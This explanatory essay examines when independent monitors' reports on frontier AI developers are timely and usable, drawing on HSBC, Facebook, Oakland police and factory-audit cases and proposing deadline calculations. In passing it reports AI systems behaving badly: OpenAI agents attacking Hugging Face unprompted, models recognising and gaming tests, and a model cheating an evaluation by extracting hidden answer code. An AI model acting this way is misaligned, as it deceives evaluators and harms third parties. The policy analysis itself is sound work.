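# Timely and usable reports from independent monitors of AI developers

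## What independent monitors do and when a report is timely and usable

An independent monitor of an AI developer is an outside person or body that checks the company's claims about safety and reports on them. Auditors, evaluators and assessors are all monitors in this sense. They focus on a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems and hold most of the evidence about how risky those systems are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not simply publish that evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A monitor can examine the confidential material and give everyone else a reasoned conclusion.

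A monitor's conclusion can affect a developer's decision to release a new model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, assessed OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers who find a model very capable in biology or hacking may make it decline certain requests from the general public, and those who find it lying or doing things nobody assigned may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. A model can go through repeated rounds of testing and fixing before the company decides whether to release it. If a monitor found, for example, that a model's safeguards let through a class of dangerous biology questions, the developer would have grounds to repair the safeguards first or to delay the release.

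SecureBio had only four business days to find anything of the kind, after agreeing on five with OpenAI and reducing the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Nobody knows whether the extra weeks would have changed the release, but testing before release has changed other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety issues that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in time for developers to address them before launch.

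### Claims, tests and audits

A safety claim is a developer's statement about its models' risks, its safeguards or its compliance with its own policy that is specific enough for a monitor to check against evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A company's statement that safety is its highest priority is not a safety claim in this sense, because no test could count against it.

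Developers can set out their grounds for a claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the biology claim, a developer might argue that people who try to make such weapons get stuck at certain laboratory steps, that the model does badly on questions about those steps, and that it therefore gives them no meaningful help. A reviewer may accept the test scores and still reject the argument, because the questions might test general knowledge of microbiology rather than the steps that matter. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers checking the whole chain from evidence to conclusion in this way for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

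An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit uses non-public information to check claims and practices against a stated standard, and it ends with a stated conclusion. Its evidence includes evaluations and can also include governance records, details of training and interviews with staff. If an evaluator sends a hundred dangerous requests to a model and it refuses them all, an auditor would also check whether the company runs the same safeguards on every product that contains the model, and whether it has changed them since the test. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They did count one review of an Anthropic risk report, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

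Some outsiders whom a developer brings in do not check its claims. The Frontier Model Forum's category of third-party assessment includes work by specialists who fill gaps in a developer's expertise or staffing. A biologist whom the company hires to design a test may do valuable work, but is closer to a contractor than to a monitor.

An embedded assessor is an outside monitor who works for a period inside the developer, with access to internal systems or staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees began such work at Anthropic in October 2026, with company hardware and office space. Inside AI companies, "monitor" can also mean software that watches AI agents, the programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*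 describes a pilot involving both kinds of monitor, which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One researcher from each nonprofit spent three weeks checking how well OpenAI's software watched the agents.

Independent monitors include METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator; the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the UK government; and Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, works as an evaluator for Anthropic. Each kind of monitor has a weakness. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its partly free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can retain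 enough experts or keep pace with the industry, and they would leave most audits to private bodies under public oversight. Some of them have a stake in that preference because they work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI developers.

### When a report is timely

Whether a report is timely depends on the decision it is meant to inform. It is late if the decision-maker has already decided or if its evidence no longer describes the system. A biology assessment that arrives a week after launch may be accurate but useless for the release decision. It could still be in time for a decision about restricting the model or about the safeguards its successor needs.

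Stale evidence is harder to notice because the report may still arrive on time. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the assessment was made may mislead in some respects within days or weeks. Two measures help identify stale evidence. Reporting lag is the time from the end of the period that the monitor examined to the delivery of the report. Evidence age is how old the evidence in the latest report is when someone relies on it.

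In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring software as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, and the public learned of the findings on 22 October, a reporting lag of 93 days for the public. That lag is fixed, but the evidence keeps ageing, so someone who relied on the published summary on 1 December would have been using evidence at least 133 days old. OpenAI was also expanding the system while the researchers were still assessing it.

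A report's age alone does not determine whether its findings still hold. A finding about how a company's managers handle safety warnings may hold for many months, but a finding about one safeguard may lapse with the next update. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors attach validity conditions to each finding, which state the assumptions it depends on, and that the finding lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. For the biology claim, the conditions might name the model version and the safeguards that the monitor tested. A new version would then void the finding even if the report were a week old. Brundage and colleagues also recommend periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated checks on the parts that change fastest.

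Some reviews have to come much earlier than the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a review of test methods is most useful early, when the developer can still refine the tests. If a monitor points out in the last week before release that a test measures the wrong thing, the company has to either delay the release or rely on a result it knows is weak.

If the launch date is fixed, a monitor may be able to finish its report on time only by checking less. The report's value then depends on whether readers can see what the monitor left out.

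### When a report is usable

A report is usable if its reader can find the conclusion and tell how sure the monitor is of it, what the monitor did not check, and what to do next. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure with similar contents: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

For example, a monitor reviewing the claim that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons should say early in its report, in plain words, whether it thinks the evidence supports the claim. Test scores alone are not enough, because most people who have to decide on a release cannot tell whether 60 per cent on a laboratory-protocol test is alarming.

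How confident a monitor can be depends partly on how much it had to take on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors at the lower assurance levels rely heavily on information from the company, while those at the highest level can rule out significant deception. A finding that holds only if the company's test records are complete is weaker than one based on tests the monitor ran itself, and readers should be able to tell which kind they are getting.

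The state of the science also limits what monitors can report. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. However, Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. Because confidence can differ this much between questions, a single confidence grade for a whole report would hide information that a decision-maker needs.

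A report should be equally plain about its gaps. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", as quoted by NDTV. After the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs that OpenAI told them it had made. Without that statement, many readers would have assumed the repairs were confirmed. A report should also explain why each gap exists, because a regulator would want to respond differently depending on whether the monitor judged the question unimportant, ran out of time or was refused by the company.

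Recommendations should give the people deciding on a release a specific action and a way of telling when the company has completed it. For example, a report could advise holding back general access until the model refuses a named class of requests, and then repeating the test. Advice to "strengthen biosecurity testing" is too vague to help them.

### Who reads the reports

A report that passes these tests for one reader can fail them for another. The developer's board has to judge whether management's plans are acceptable and whether management has dealt with earlier findings, so directors need to know the conclusion, how serious it is and who must act. The company's safety staff need almost all the remaining detail, including the exact prompts, model version and settings, so that they can reproduce a failure and test a fix. In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the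 public received a broad summary.

A regulator needs a report that compares the findings with the rule or published policy the company may have breached, and that includes enough evidence to act on if the company disputes them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and giving others a summary or a version with sensitive material removed.

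Investors and insurers compare companies, so they need the same measures from one report to the next. Insurers cannot easily price cover for harms they cannot estimate, and some exclude AI-related harms. Brundage and colleagues argue that standardised, quantifiable audit data could help insurers offer that cover, with better terms for businesses that build on audited models.

Members of the public are the least able to check any of this. They need the conclusion in ordinary language, along with who funded the monitor, what access it had and whether the company removed anything. Financial auditing shows how the public can misread a report. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in which the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise something more modest. Cutting the limitations from a public summary to save space harms these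 readers most, because they are unlikely to know the limitations already.

### The pledges of September 2026

AI developers publicly committed to outside checking in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to grant "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", who would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 12 September that such evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them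 too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September executives of both companies, along with those of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, to have a board committee receive the evaluator's reports. An outside evaluator need not have employee-like access, however. OpenAI cited the Accord when it signed agreements with four assessors in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised.

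## How monitors' reports came late or went unused in other fields

Governments, courts and retailers sent outside monitors into organisations long before AI developers agreed to admit them. Some of those monitors reported on schedule but changed very little. Four arrangements failed in ways that matter for AI: monitorships of companies that had broken US law, privacy assessments of Facebook, court-approved monitoring of police departments, and safety audits of clothing factories. These cases show how monitoring can fail, but not how often it does, since they are well known partly because they went wrong.

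### Corporate monitorships and the sealed HSBC report

In a corporate monitorship, a company that broke the law must accept an outside monitor of its reforms. In the United States, monitorships are often part of a deferred prosecution agreement. The company admits to a set of facts and promises to reform, and prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them if it keeps that promise. Prosecutors accept these agreements partly because convicting a large company can hurt employees and pension funds that had no part in the crime. The company pays the monitor, who is frequently a former prosecutor. According to *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), monitors' reports rarely become public because of concerns about trade secrets.

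The bank HSBC entered such an agreement in December 2012, after drug traffickers laundered about $881 million through its US subsidiary. It forfeited $1.256 billion and agreed to hire a monitor, whom the government had to approve. The agreement was to last five years, and the monitor had to send the bank and the government periodic reports on HSBC's controls against money laundering. The agreement's terms kept these reports from the public, according to *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the Second Circuit appeal ruling that settled who could read them.

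By April 2015, more than two years into the agreement, the monitor had delivered his first annual follow-up report, which the government summarised in a letter to the trial judge. The monitor believed HSBC was acting in good faith, but he found its progress "too slow" in some instances and thought it had "a substantial amount of work left to do". Senior managers in one business line had failed to cooperate properly with internal compliance reviews.

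The judge ordered the government to file the full report with the court. In November 2015 Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had complained about HSBC to a consumer finance regulator, wrote to the judge suggesting that the report might be relevant to his complaint. The judge treated the letter as a request to unseal the report. In January 2016 he ordered it released with redactions and with five of its six appendices still sealed. HSBC and the government appealed, and the report stayed sealed during the appeal. The appeal judges reversed the order on 12 July 2017, about five months before the agreement was due to end.

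The Second Circuit decided the appeal on the limits of judges' powers, not on whether the public would benefit from reading the report. The public has a presumptive right to see a document that a court needs for its own work. The court held that the trial judge did not need this one, because a judge has no authority to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless something improper comes to light. Neither slow reform nor flaws in the bank's culture that its leaders were working to fix counted as impropriety. Anyone who wants outsiders to read a monitor's findings therefore has to write that into the original agreement, because a court may not be able to add it later.

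The prosecutors, who had to decide whether HSBC had earned the dismissal of its charges, did have the report in time, but it was no use to anyone else, including customers like Moore. The government argued that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals the bank's weaknesses. Monitors depend on employees who talk to them frankly, and employees are likely to be more careful if they expect their words to be published. These are good reasons to withhold interview notes and descriptions of specific weaknesses, but not the monitor's overall conclusion, which the government had already put in its letter to the court. The trial judge's redacted version, which was never released, might have protected the sensitive parts while making the rest public.

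Monitors whose reports stay secret may still restrain a company. Gallo and colleagues studied 193 agreements that the Justice Department made with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019, a third of which required a monitor. They compared the change in violations at companies with monitors against the change at companies without them (a difference-in-differences design), so a trend that affected both groups equally would cancel out. They counted many kinds of violation, from accounting and bribery to environmental and employment law.

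While a monitor was on site, companies committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than companies without one. The average company in the sample committed 46 violations over the whole period, so the drop is about 8 to 12 violations. After the monitor left, violations rose back to their earlier level.

Prosecutors impose monitors more often on companies with severe offences and less often on those that confess voluntarily. To account for this, Gallo and colleagues matched companies on their characteristics and the wording of their agreements, and the result held. They also considered whether regulators go easier on a company that already has a monitor. Inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency did not fall during monitorships, which counts against that explanation, though the evidence covers only one agency. The remaining weakness is that researchers can count only the violations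 that come to light.

Gallo and colleagues also used machine learning to measure how executives talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted parts of their calls with investors. The measure improved while the monitor was present and fell back afterwards. Changes lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer. Monitors cost companies roughly 2 per cent of net income, and monitored companies also innovated less, as measured by patents, even after the monitor had gone. These losses may be why managers relax their efforts.

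These results suggest that a monitor's presence may have more effect than its reports, although comparing companies with and without monitors cannot separate the two effects. An AI developer that hosts assessors for a few weeks and then relies on their reports may therefore benefit less than it expects.

### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled a civil complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about how much of their information other companies' apps could get. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and obtain independent assessments of it for twenty years. Facebook chose and hired the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, and an FTC official had to approve the choice. The first assessment covered 180 days and each later one covered two years, and the assessor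 had 60 days after each period ended to finish the report. Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, but it could keep the later ones until the FTC asked for them, and then had ten days to hand them over.

The FTC had reasons to think this would work. Some members of the public wanted it to fine Facebook at once. The FTC (2012) replied to one of them that it had no power to impose penalties for the original conduct, but could seek them for any breach of the new order, which included regular audits. The design also meant that a small agency did not have to inspect a very large company itself. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that PwC's first assessment had involved fifteen weeks at the company's headquarters and more than 65 meetings.

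The reports met their deadlines. PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2017) covered the two years to 11 February 2017 and was dated 12 April, exactly 60 days later. By then, the oldest events it covered were 26 months old, and PwC's conclusion did not reflect a serious breach that had already taken place.

That breach involved Cambridge Analytica, a data-mining firm that obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that an app gathered the data in 2014, its developer sold the data to the firm, and Facebook found out in late 2015. *FOIA Cases*, a page by the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016. By either account, the affair spanned two assessment periods. PwC nevertheless concluded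 in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) noted that the public version of PwC's report did not show whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale. Even if Facebook had told PwC as soon as it found out, PwC's next report would still have been more than a year away.

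More frequent reports might not have helped much, because PwC relied on Facebook to define what it was checking. Facebook (2015) told the FTC's staff that its privacy programme consisted of nine assertions by management and 61 controls to support them. An assertion might be that the company has a process for identifying privacy risks, and a control might be a yearly meeting at which managers review them. PwC tested whether the controls were operating, but did not decide which controls a company like Facebook ought to have.

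Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, argued that such an assessment can become circular, because management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify that it is. One security expert she quoted compared the company to a high jumper who designs the bar. Another explained that a weaker assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a more demanding auditor tries to set a weak one and sees whether the system accepts it. Gray also observed that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that companies overlooked, and an assessor who starts from management's assertions is unlikely to find those.

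The Cambridge Analytica affair supports her point. Facebook still allowed apps to collect this kind of data in 2014, and the developer broke the rules by selling it. An assessor who checked only whether Facebook followed its own rules would have found nothing wrong with the collection. But Gray's paper has limits. She worked from heavily redacted reports and could not be sure which auditing standards PwC had applied. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* also notes that she had moved from the FTC to DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. She criticised Google's assessments as well as Facebook's.

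The FTC's staff had their own doubts well before the scandal. According to emails that EPIC (2018) obtained, they thought that the 2015 report did "not demonstrate whether and how Facebook addressed the impact of acquisitions", and they asked whether PwC had examined this. PwC sent its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", to pass on to the FTC, though it offered to speak to the FTC directly. It said it had left independently run affiliates out of the assessment, except where they used Facebook's own controls. Facebook introduced a new control for acquisitions in 2015. Two years later the staff asked about acquisitions again, and PwC confirmed in a short letter that Facebook's description matched the controls it had tested.

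In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook had little evidence of checking how phone makers and other device manufacturers handled the user data it gave them. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reported that Facebook responded by changing the standard for later assessments. A company is entitled to argue that a standard is wrong, but if it can replace the standard that produced an unwelcome finding, the next report may look clean even though the problem remains.

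Outsiders could not have noticed any of this at the time. PwC (2017) stated that its report was solely for Facebook's management and the FTC. The public saw the report only in April 2018, a year after PwC finished it and a month after EPIC (2018) filed a freedom of information request. More than half of its 54 pages were completely blacked out. By then the FTC had reopened its investigation of Facebook, so the report was no longer much use as a warning.

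The FTC later rewrote the arrangement, and the changes addressed what had gone wrong. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) bars the assessor from basing any finding primarily on management's assertions or attestations (formal statements that a fact is true). The assessor must identify the specific evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and send every report to the FTC within ten days of its completion. The order also extends the assessment to WhatsApp, which Facebook owns.

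The two-year cycle remains, but the order adds faster reporting. The assessor meets a committee of independent directors every quarter, partly without management in the room. When Facebook confirms that an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report the incident to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. If that rule had applied when Facebook learned of the Cambridge Analytica sale, the FTC and PwC could have had Facebook's own account by early 2016, with an update every 30 days, well before the scale of the affair became public in 2018.

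The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and it did find gaps and weaknesses. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reported that Protiviti thought Facebook had laid the foundations for a better programme but had moved too slowly in several areas. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the new rules helped, because the assessor and the privacy programme had also changed.

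Even after the reform, the report remained largely secret. Protti (2021), writing as Facebook's chief privacy officer for products in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, said that it had gone to the FTC, the Justice Department and the board's privacy committee. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, explained that a journalist had obtained a copy through a freedom of information request, but it was so heavily redacted that he could not judge whether Facebook was complying with the order. Better evidence had made the report more useful to the regulator and the board, but had done little for the public.

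### Police monitoring in Oakland

When residents or the federal government sue a US city over police abuses, the city may settle by accepting a consent decree, a list of reforms that a judge enforces. The city pays a court-approved monitor to report regularly on how many of the reforms the police have completed. Oakland, California, agreed to such a settlement in January 2003, after residents accused a group of officers known as the Riders of beating people and planting evidence. The agreement was meant to last five years, but the court was still supervising the police department more than twenty years later.

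Oakland's police monitors reported often and publicly, but no report, good or bad, ended the monitoring. The police would complete most of the reforms and then fall short on a few, or a new scandal would raise doubts about work they had already finished. In 2014, Robert Warshaw, the monitor from 2010, also gained powers to direct the reforms he was assessing. A monitor in that position is partly judging his own work. He also loses income when he declares the job complete, which gives critics a reason to distrust his findings even if he is honest.

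Still, there is a good argument for leaving the end date open. If a police department knows that the monitor will leave in five years regardless, it can make cosmetic changes and wait. The corporate evidence gives this worry some support, since violations at monitored companies returned to their earlier level after the monitor left. Tying the end of monitoring to sustained compliance avoids rewarding delay, but it works only if everyone knows in advance what counts as compliance.

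In a memorandum of 13 September 2021, US Attorney General Merrick Garland set new rules for monitors in the Justice Department's settlements with state and local governments. New consent decrees would cap the monitor's fees. Monitors would serve for set terms, and a judge would review their performance and costs before renewing them. After five years the court would hold a hearing where the city could show that it deserved to be released. On a date both know from the start, the monitor and the city must argue about whether the work is finished, though the hearing does not automatically end the monitoring. The rules did not apply to Oakland, whose settlement came out of a private lawsuit.

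### Factory audits before two disasters

Western clothing brands buy from thousands of factories in countries with few state inspectors. Since the 1990s, many brands have relied on private auditors, who visit a factory for a few days and check it against a code of conduct. The factory often pays for the audit, and passing helps it win orders. The reports go to the factory, its customers or the body that runs the code, and workers rarely see them.

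In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard that covers health and safety as well as wages and working hours. A local firm had inspected the factory on RINA's behalf. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but many of the victims had been unable to escape because exits were locked and windows were barred.

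The certificate was almost new, so either the inspectors missed the hazards or the factory hid them during the visit, for example by unlocking doors it normally kept locked. An auditor who comes by appointment and speaks to workers the managers have chosen sees what the managers want to show. The auditor has been inside the building but is still relying, in another way, on the company's own account.

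Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked at least two of the clothing factories inside it against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme that European retailers used. As the scheme's defenders pointed out, its auditors examined working conditions and were not structural engineers, but a buyer who saw that a factory had passed could easily assume that the building was sound. Large cracks appeared in the walls the day before the collapse, too late for a yearly audit to report them. Workers saw the cracks, but they had no monitor to call and no safe way to refuse when managers ordered them back to work anyway.

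Private audits are cheap enough to cover many sites, and they can expose problems such as unpaid overtime. Without them, many buyers would know nothing about their suppliers. The danger is that a buyer may take a pass on a narrow checklist as a general verdict on safety. A report on an AI model could mislead in the same way if its author tested whether the model helps with biological weapons and a customer concluded that the model could safely run a company's computer systems.

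### Which failures carry over to AI developers

Outdated evidence is likely to be a bigger problem in AI than it was at Facebook because AI developers change their models so quickly. Other fields have set the time between checks by how fast the danger could develop. Nuclear inspectors, for example, time their visits according to how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon. A two-year cycle would be far too slow for a frontier AI model. Even a short cycle needs something like Facebook's 30-day incident rule to cover what happens between reports.

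AI monitors also depend on the company's account, as PwC did, though they can question the model themselves instead of taking the developer's word for how it responds. This helps less when the claim concerns training, internal use or how managers treat warnings, because the monitor then needs documents and staff that only the company can provide. A developer might also do what the Ali Enterprises managers may have done, and show the monitor a version of the system with better safeguards than the one its own staff use.

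The case for secrecy is at least as strong in AI as it was at HSBC. A detailed account of how to get past a model's biology safeguards would be a road map for doing so. However, voluntary monitors of AI developers have so far published more than corporate monitors usually do, including the summary of the OpenAI pilot. The risk is that as these arrangements become more formal, the companies' lawyers will introduce the secrecy that is customary in corporate monitorships.

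An endless monitorship like Oakland's seems unlikely at an AI developer, at least while the arrangements are voluntary, because a company that tires of its monitor can decline to renew the contract. The results of Gallo and colleagues suggest that ending too early is the more serious danger, although the companies they studied had broken the law and an AI developer that invites a monitor in may have better motives. A minimum term would protect against an early exit, and a scheduled review could still keep the monitorship from continuing indefinitely.

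Reports without consequences are probably the hardest problem to avoid. HSBC's monitor reported to prosecutors who could revive criminal charges, and Facebook faced civil penalties if it broke its order. Despite those powers, PwC's 2013 finding led only to a new standard, and the FTC's questions about acquisitions led only to more letters. The AI companies' pledges of September 2026 are voluntary, and no prosecutor is due to receive the reports, so a monitor's influence depends on directors, customers and the public, who can act on a finding only if they see it.

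| Failure mode | Where it occurred | Does it carry over to AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale snapshot | PwC's two-yearly reports on Facebook; audits at Rana Plaza before the cracks appeared | Yes, and more severely, because models and safeguards change within weeks |
| Dependence on the company's account | Facebook's management chose the assertions and controls that PwC tested; Ali Enterprises may have hidden hazards from inspectors | Yes for training, internal use and governance; less so where the monitor can test the model itself |
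| Secrecy | HSBC's sealed report; the redacted Facebook assessments, before and after the 2020 order | Yes, with stronger security reasons for it, though AI monitors have published some summaries |
| No end date | Oakland's police, under supervision for more than twenty years | Probably not while monitoring is voluntary; an early exit is the likelier danger |
| No consequence | PwC's 2013 warning about device makers, after which Facebook changed the assessment standard | Yes, and possibly worse, because voluntary pledges carry no legal penalty |

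## Setting deadlines from the decisions a report must inform

PwC finished its 2017 report on Facebook on the day it was due, but that deadline came from a fixed two-year cycle, not from a decision that the FTC or Facebook's directors had to make. A monitor of an AI developer can set a more useful deadline by starting with the date of a decision, such as a board's vote on whether to release a model, and subtracting the time needed for each step that must come before it.

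### Counting back from the decision

Before directors can use a report, the developer and the monitor have to sign a contract, and the developer has to give the monitor access to its systems and hand over documents. The monitor then analyses the evidence and writes a draft, the developer checks the draft for errors and confidential material, and the directors read the final version. The table below gives an illustrative schedule for these stages. The 20 business days for analysis match the figure in AEF-1. The other lengths are assumptions, and anyone commissioning a report should replace them with their own.

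| Stage | Starts when | Ends when | Business days | Latest start (business days before the vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer invites the monitor | Both sign | 20 | 70 |
| Access | Both have signed | The monitor can log in and query the model | 5 | 50 |
| Data delivery | The monitor sends its requests | The last item arrives | 10 | 45 |
| Analysis | The last item arrives | The monitor sends a full draft | 20 | 35 |
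| Company review | The draft arrives | The company returns its comments | 5 | 15 |
| Delivery or publication | The comments arrive | The board votes | 10 | 10 |

On this schedule, work begins 14 weeks before the vote, although the analysis takes only four. If the monitor stops collecting evidence when the analysis starts, the evidence will be seven weeks old when the directors vote. The directors can read a confidential report before the public version is ready. But if customers or regulators must also make decisions by the release date, the public version has to come out before then too.

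Each stage needs its own deadline because otherwise delays in earlier stages reduce the time left for analysis. If the company delivers its data ten days late and the vote is not postponed, the monitor has ten days to do twenty days' work, and readers may blame the monitor for a thin report. Separate deadlines make it clear who was late, and the contract can specify what happens when one is missed. Extending the monitor's deadline by a day for every day the data are late would protect the analysis, but it would also let a company postpone an unwelcome report by stalling. When the release date is fixed, it is safer for the monitor to report on time and list what the company failed to deliver.

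Preparation can save some of this time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies and evaluators follow emerging standards to shorten negotiations, and that each company appoint a liaison to coordinate the work. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need prompt answers to follow-up questions, and that independent mediators should resolve disputes over access quickly. The contract alone can take substantial work, and METR had the law firm Neal & Leroy advise it on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its 2026 assessment of four AI developers. If the contract and accounts are already in place, the illustrative schedule shrinks from 14 weeks to nine.

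### How old the evidence gets

A monitor that reports at regular intervals also has to consider how old its evidence will become before the next report. Let T be the interval between reports and L the reporting lag. The evidence is L old on the day of publication and L + T old just before the next report replaces it, so its average age over the interval is L + T/2. Evidence from the beginning of the period the monitor examined is older than this.

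PwC's later reports on Facebook had an interval of 24 months and a lag of two months. Even a reader who received each report on the day PwC finished it would have relied on evidence that was 14 months old on average and 26 at worst.

Whether such an age is acceptable for AI depends on how much the systems improve in the meantime. One measure of improvement is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic estimated in 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every four months. If that trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months, as shown below for two possible schedules.

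| Schedule | Age at publication | Average age | Age just before the next report | Growth in task length at the average age | Growth at the maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, three-month lag | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 4.8 times | 13 times |
| Quarterly, one-month lag | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |

Under the annual schedule, a typical reader would rely on tests of models that could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as those the newest models could handle. A monitor that has tested only the older models cannot say much about what the newest ones can do, although being able to handle tasks five times as long does not necessarily make a model five times as dangerous.

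The ages in the table are exact, but the growth columns are only a rough guide because they depend heavily on the trend. If the doubling time were eight months, task length would grow 2.2 times over nine months and 3.7 times over fifteen. The time horizon is also becoming hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

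Cutting the lag by a month lowers the average age by a month, twice as much as cutting the interval by a month. But a monitor that reports once a year can gain more by reporting more often, because its interval has many more months to cut. With a three-month lag, moving from annual to quarterly reports lowers the average age from 9 months to 4.5, while keeping annual reports and cutting the lag to one month lowers it only to 7. Once reports are quarterly, most of the remaining age comes from the lag, so faster writing and review matter more than extra reports.

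### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its intervals on how fast a state could do harm. It starts with the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal components of a bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates:

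- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- one to three weeks for pure compounds of these materials, such as plutonium oxide
- one to three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel, which has been inside a reactor
- 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium

The estimates assume that the state already has the factories it needs, has practised with dummy components and has built the non-nuclear parts. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

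The agency then sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA listed one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and one year for material that needs much more processing. Inspectors visit often enough to meet these goals. The IAEA may allow more time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

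The goals match the conversion times only approximately. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors who took the full month to notice the loss would be about three weeks too late to stop the conversion. But anyone can see that gap by comparing the goal with the estimate behind it. The FTC's two-year cycle for Facebook came with no comparable estimate of how quickly a privacy failure could spread.

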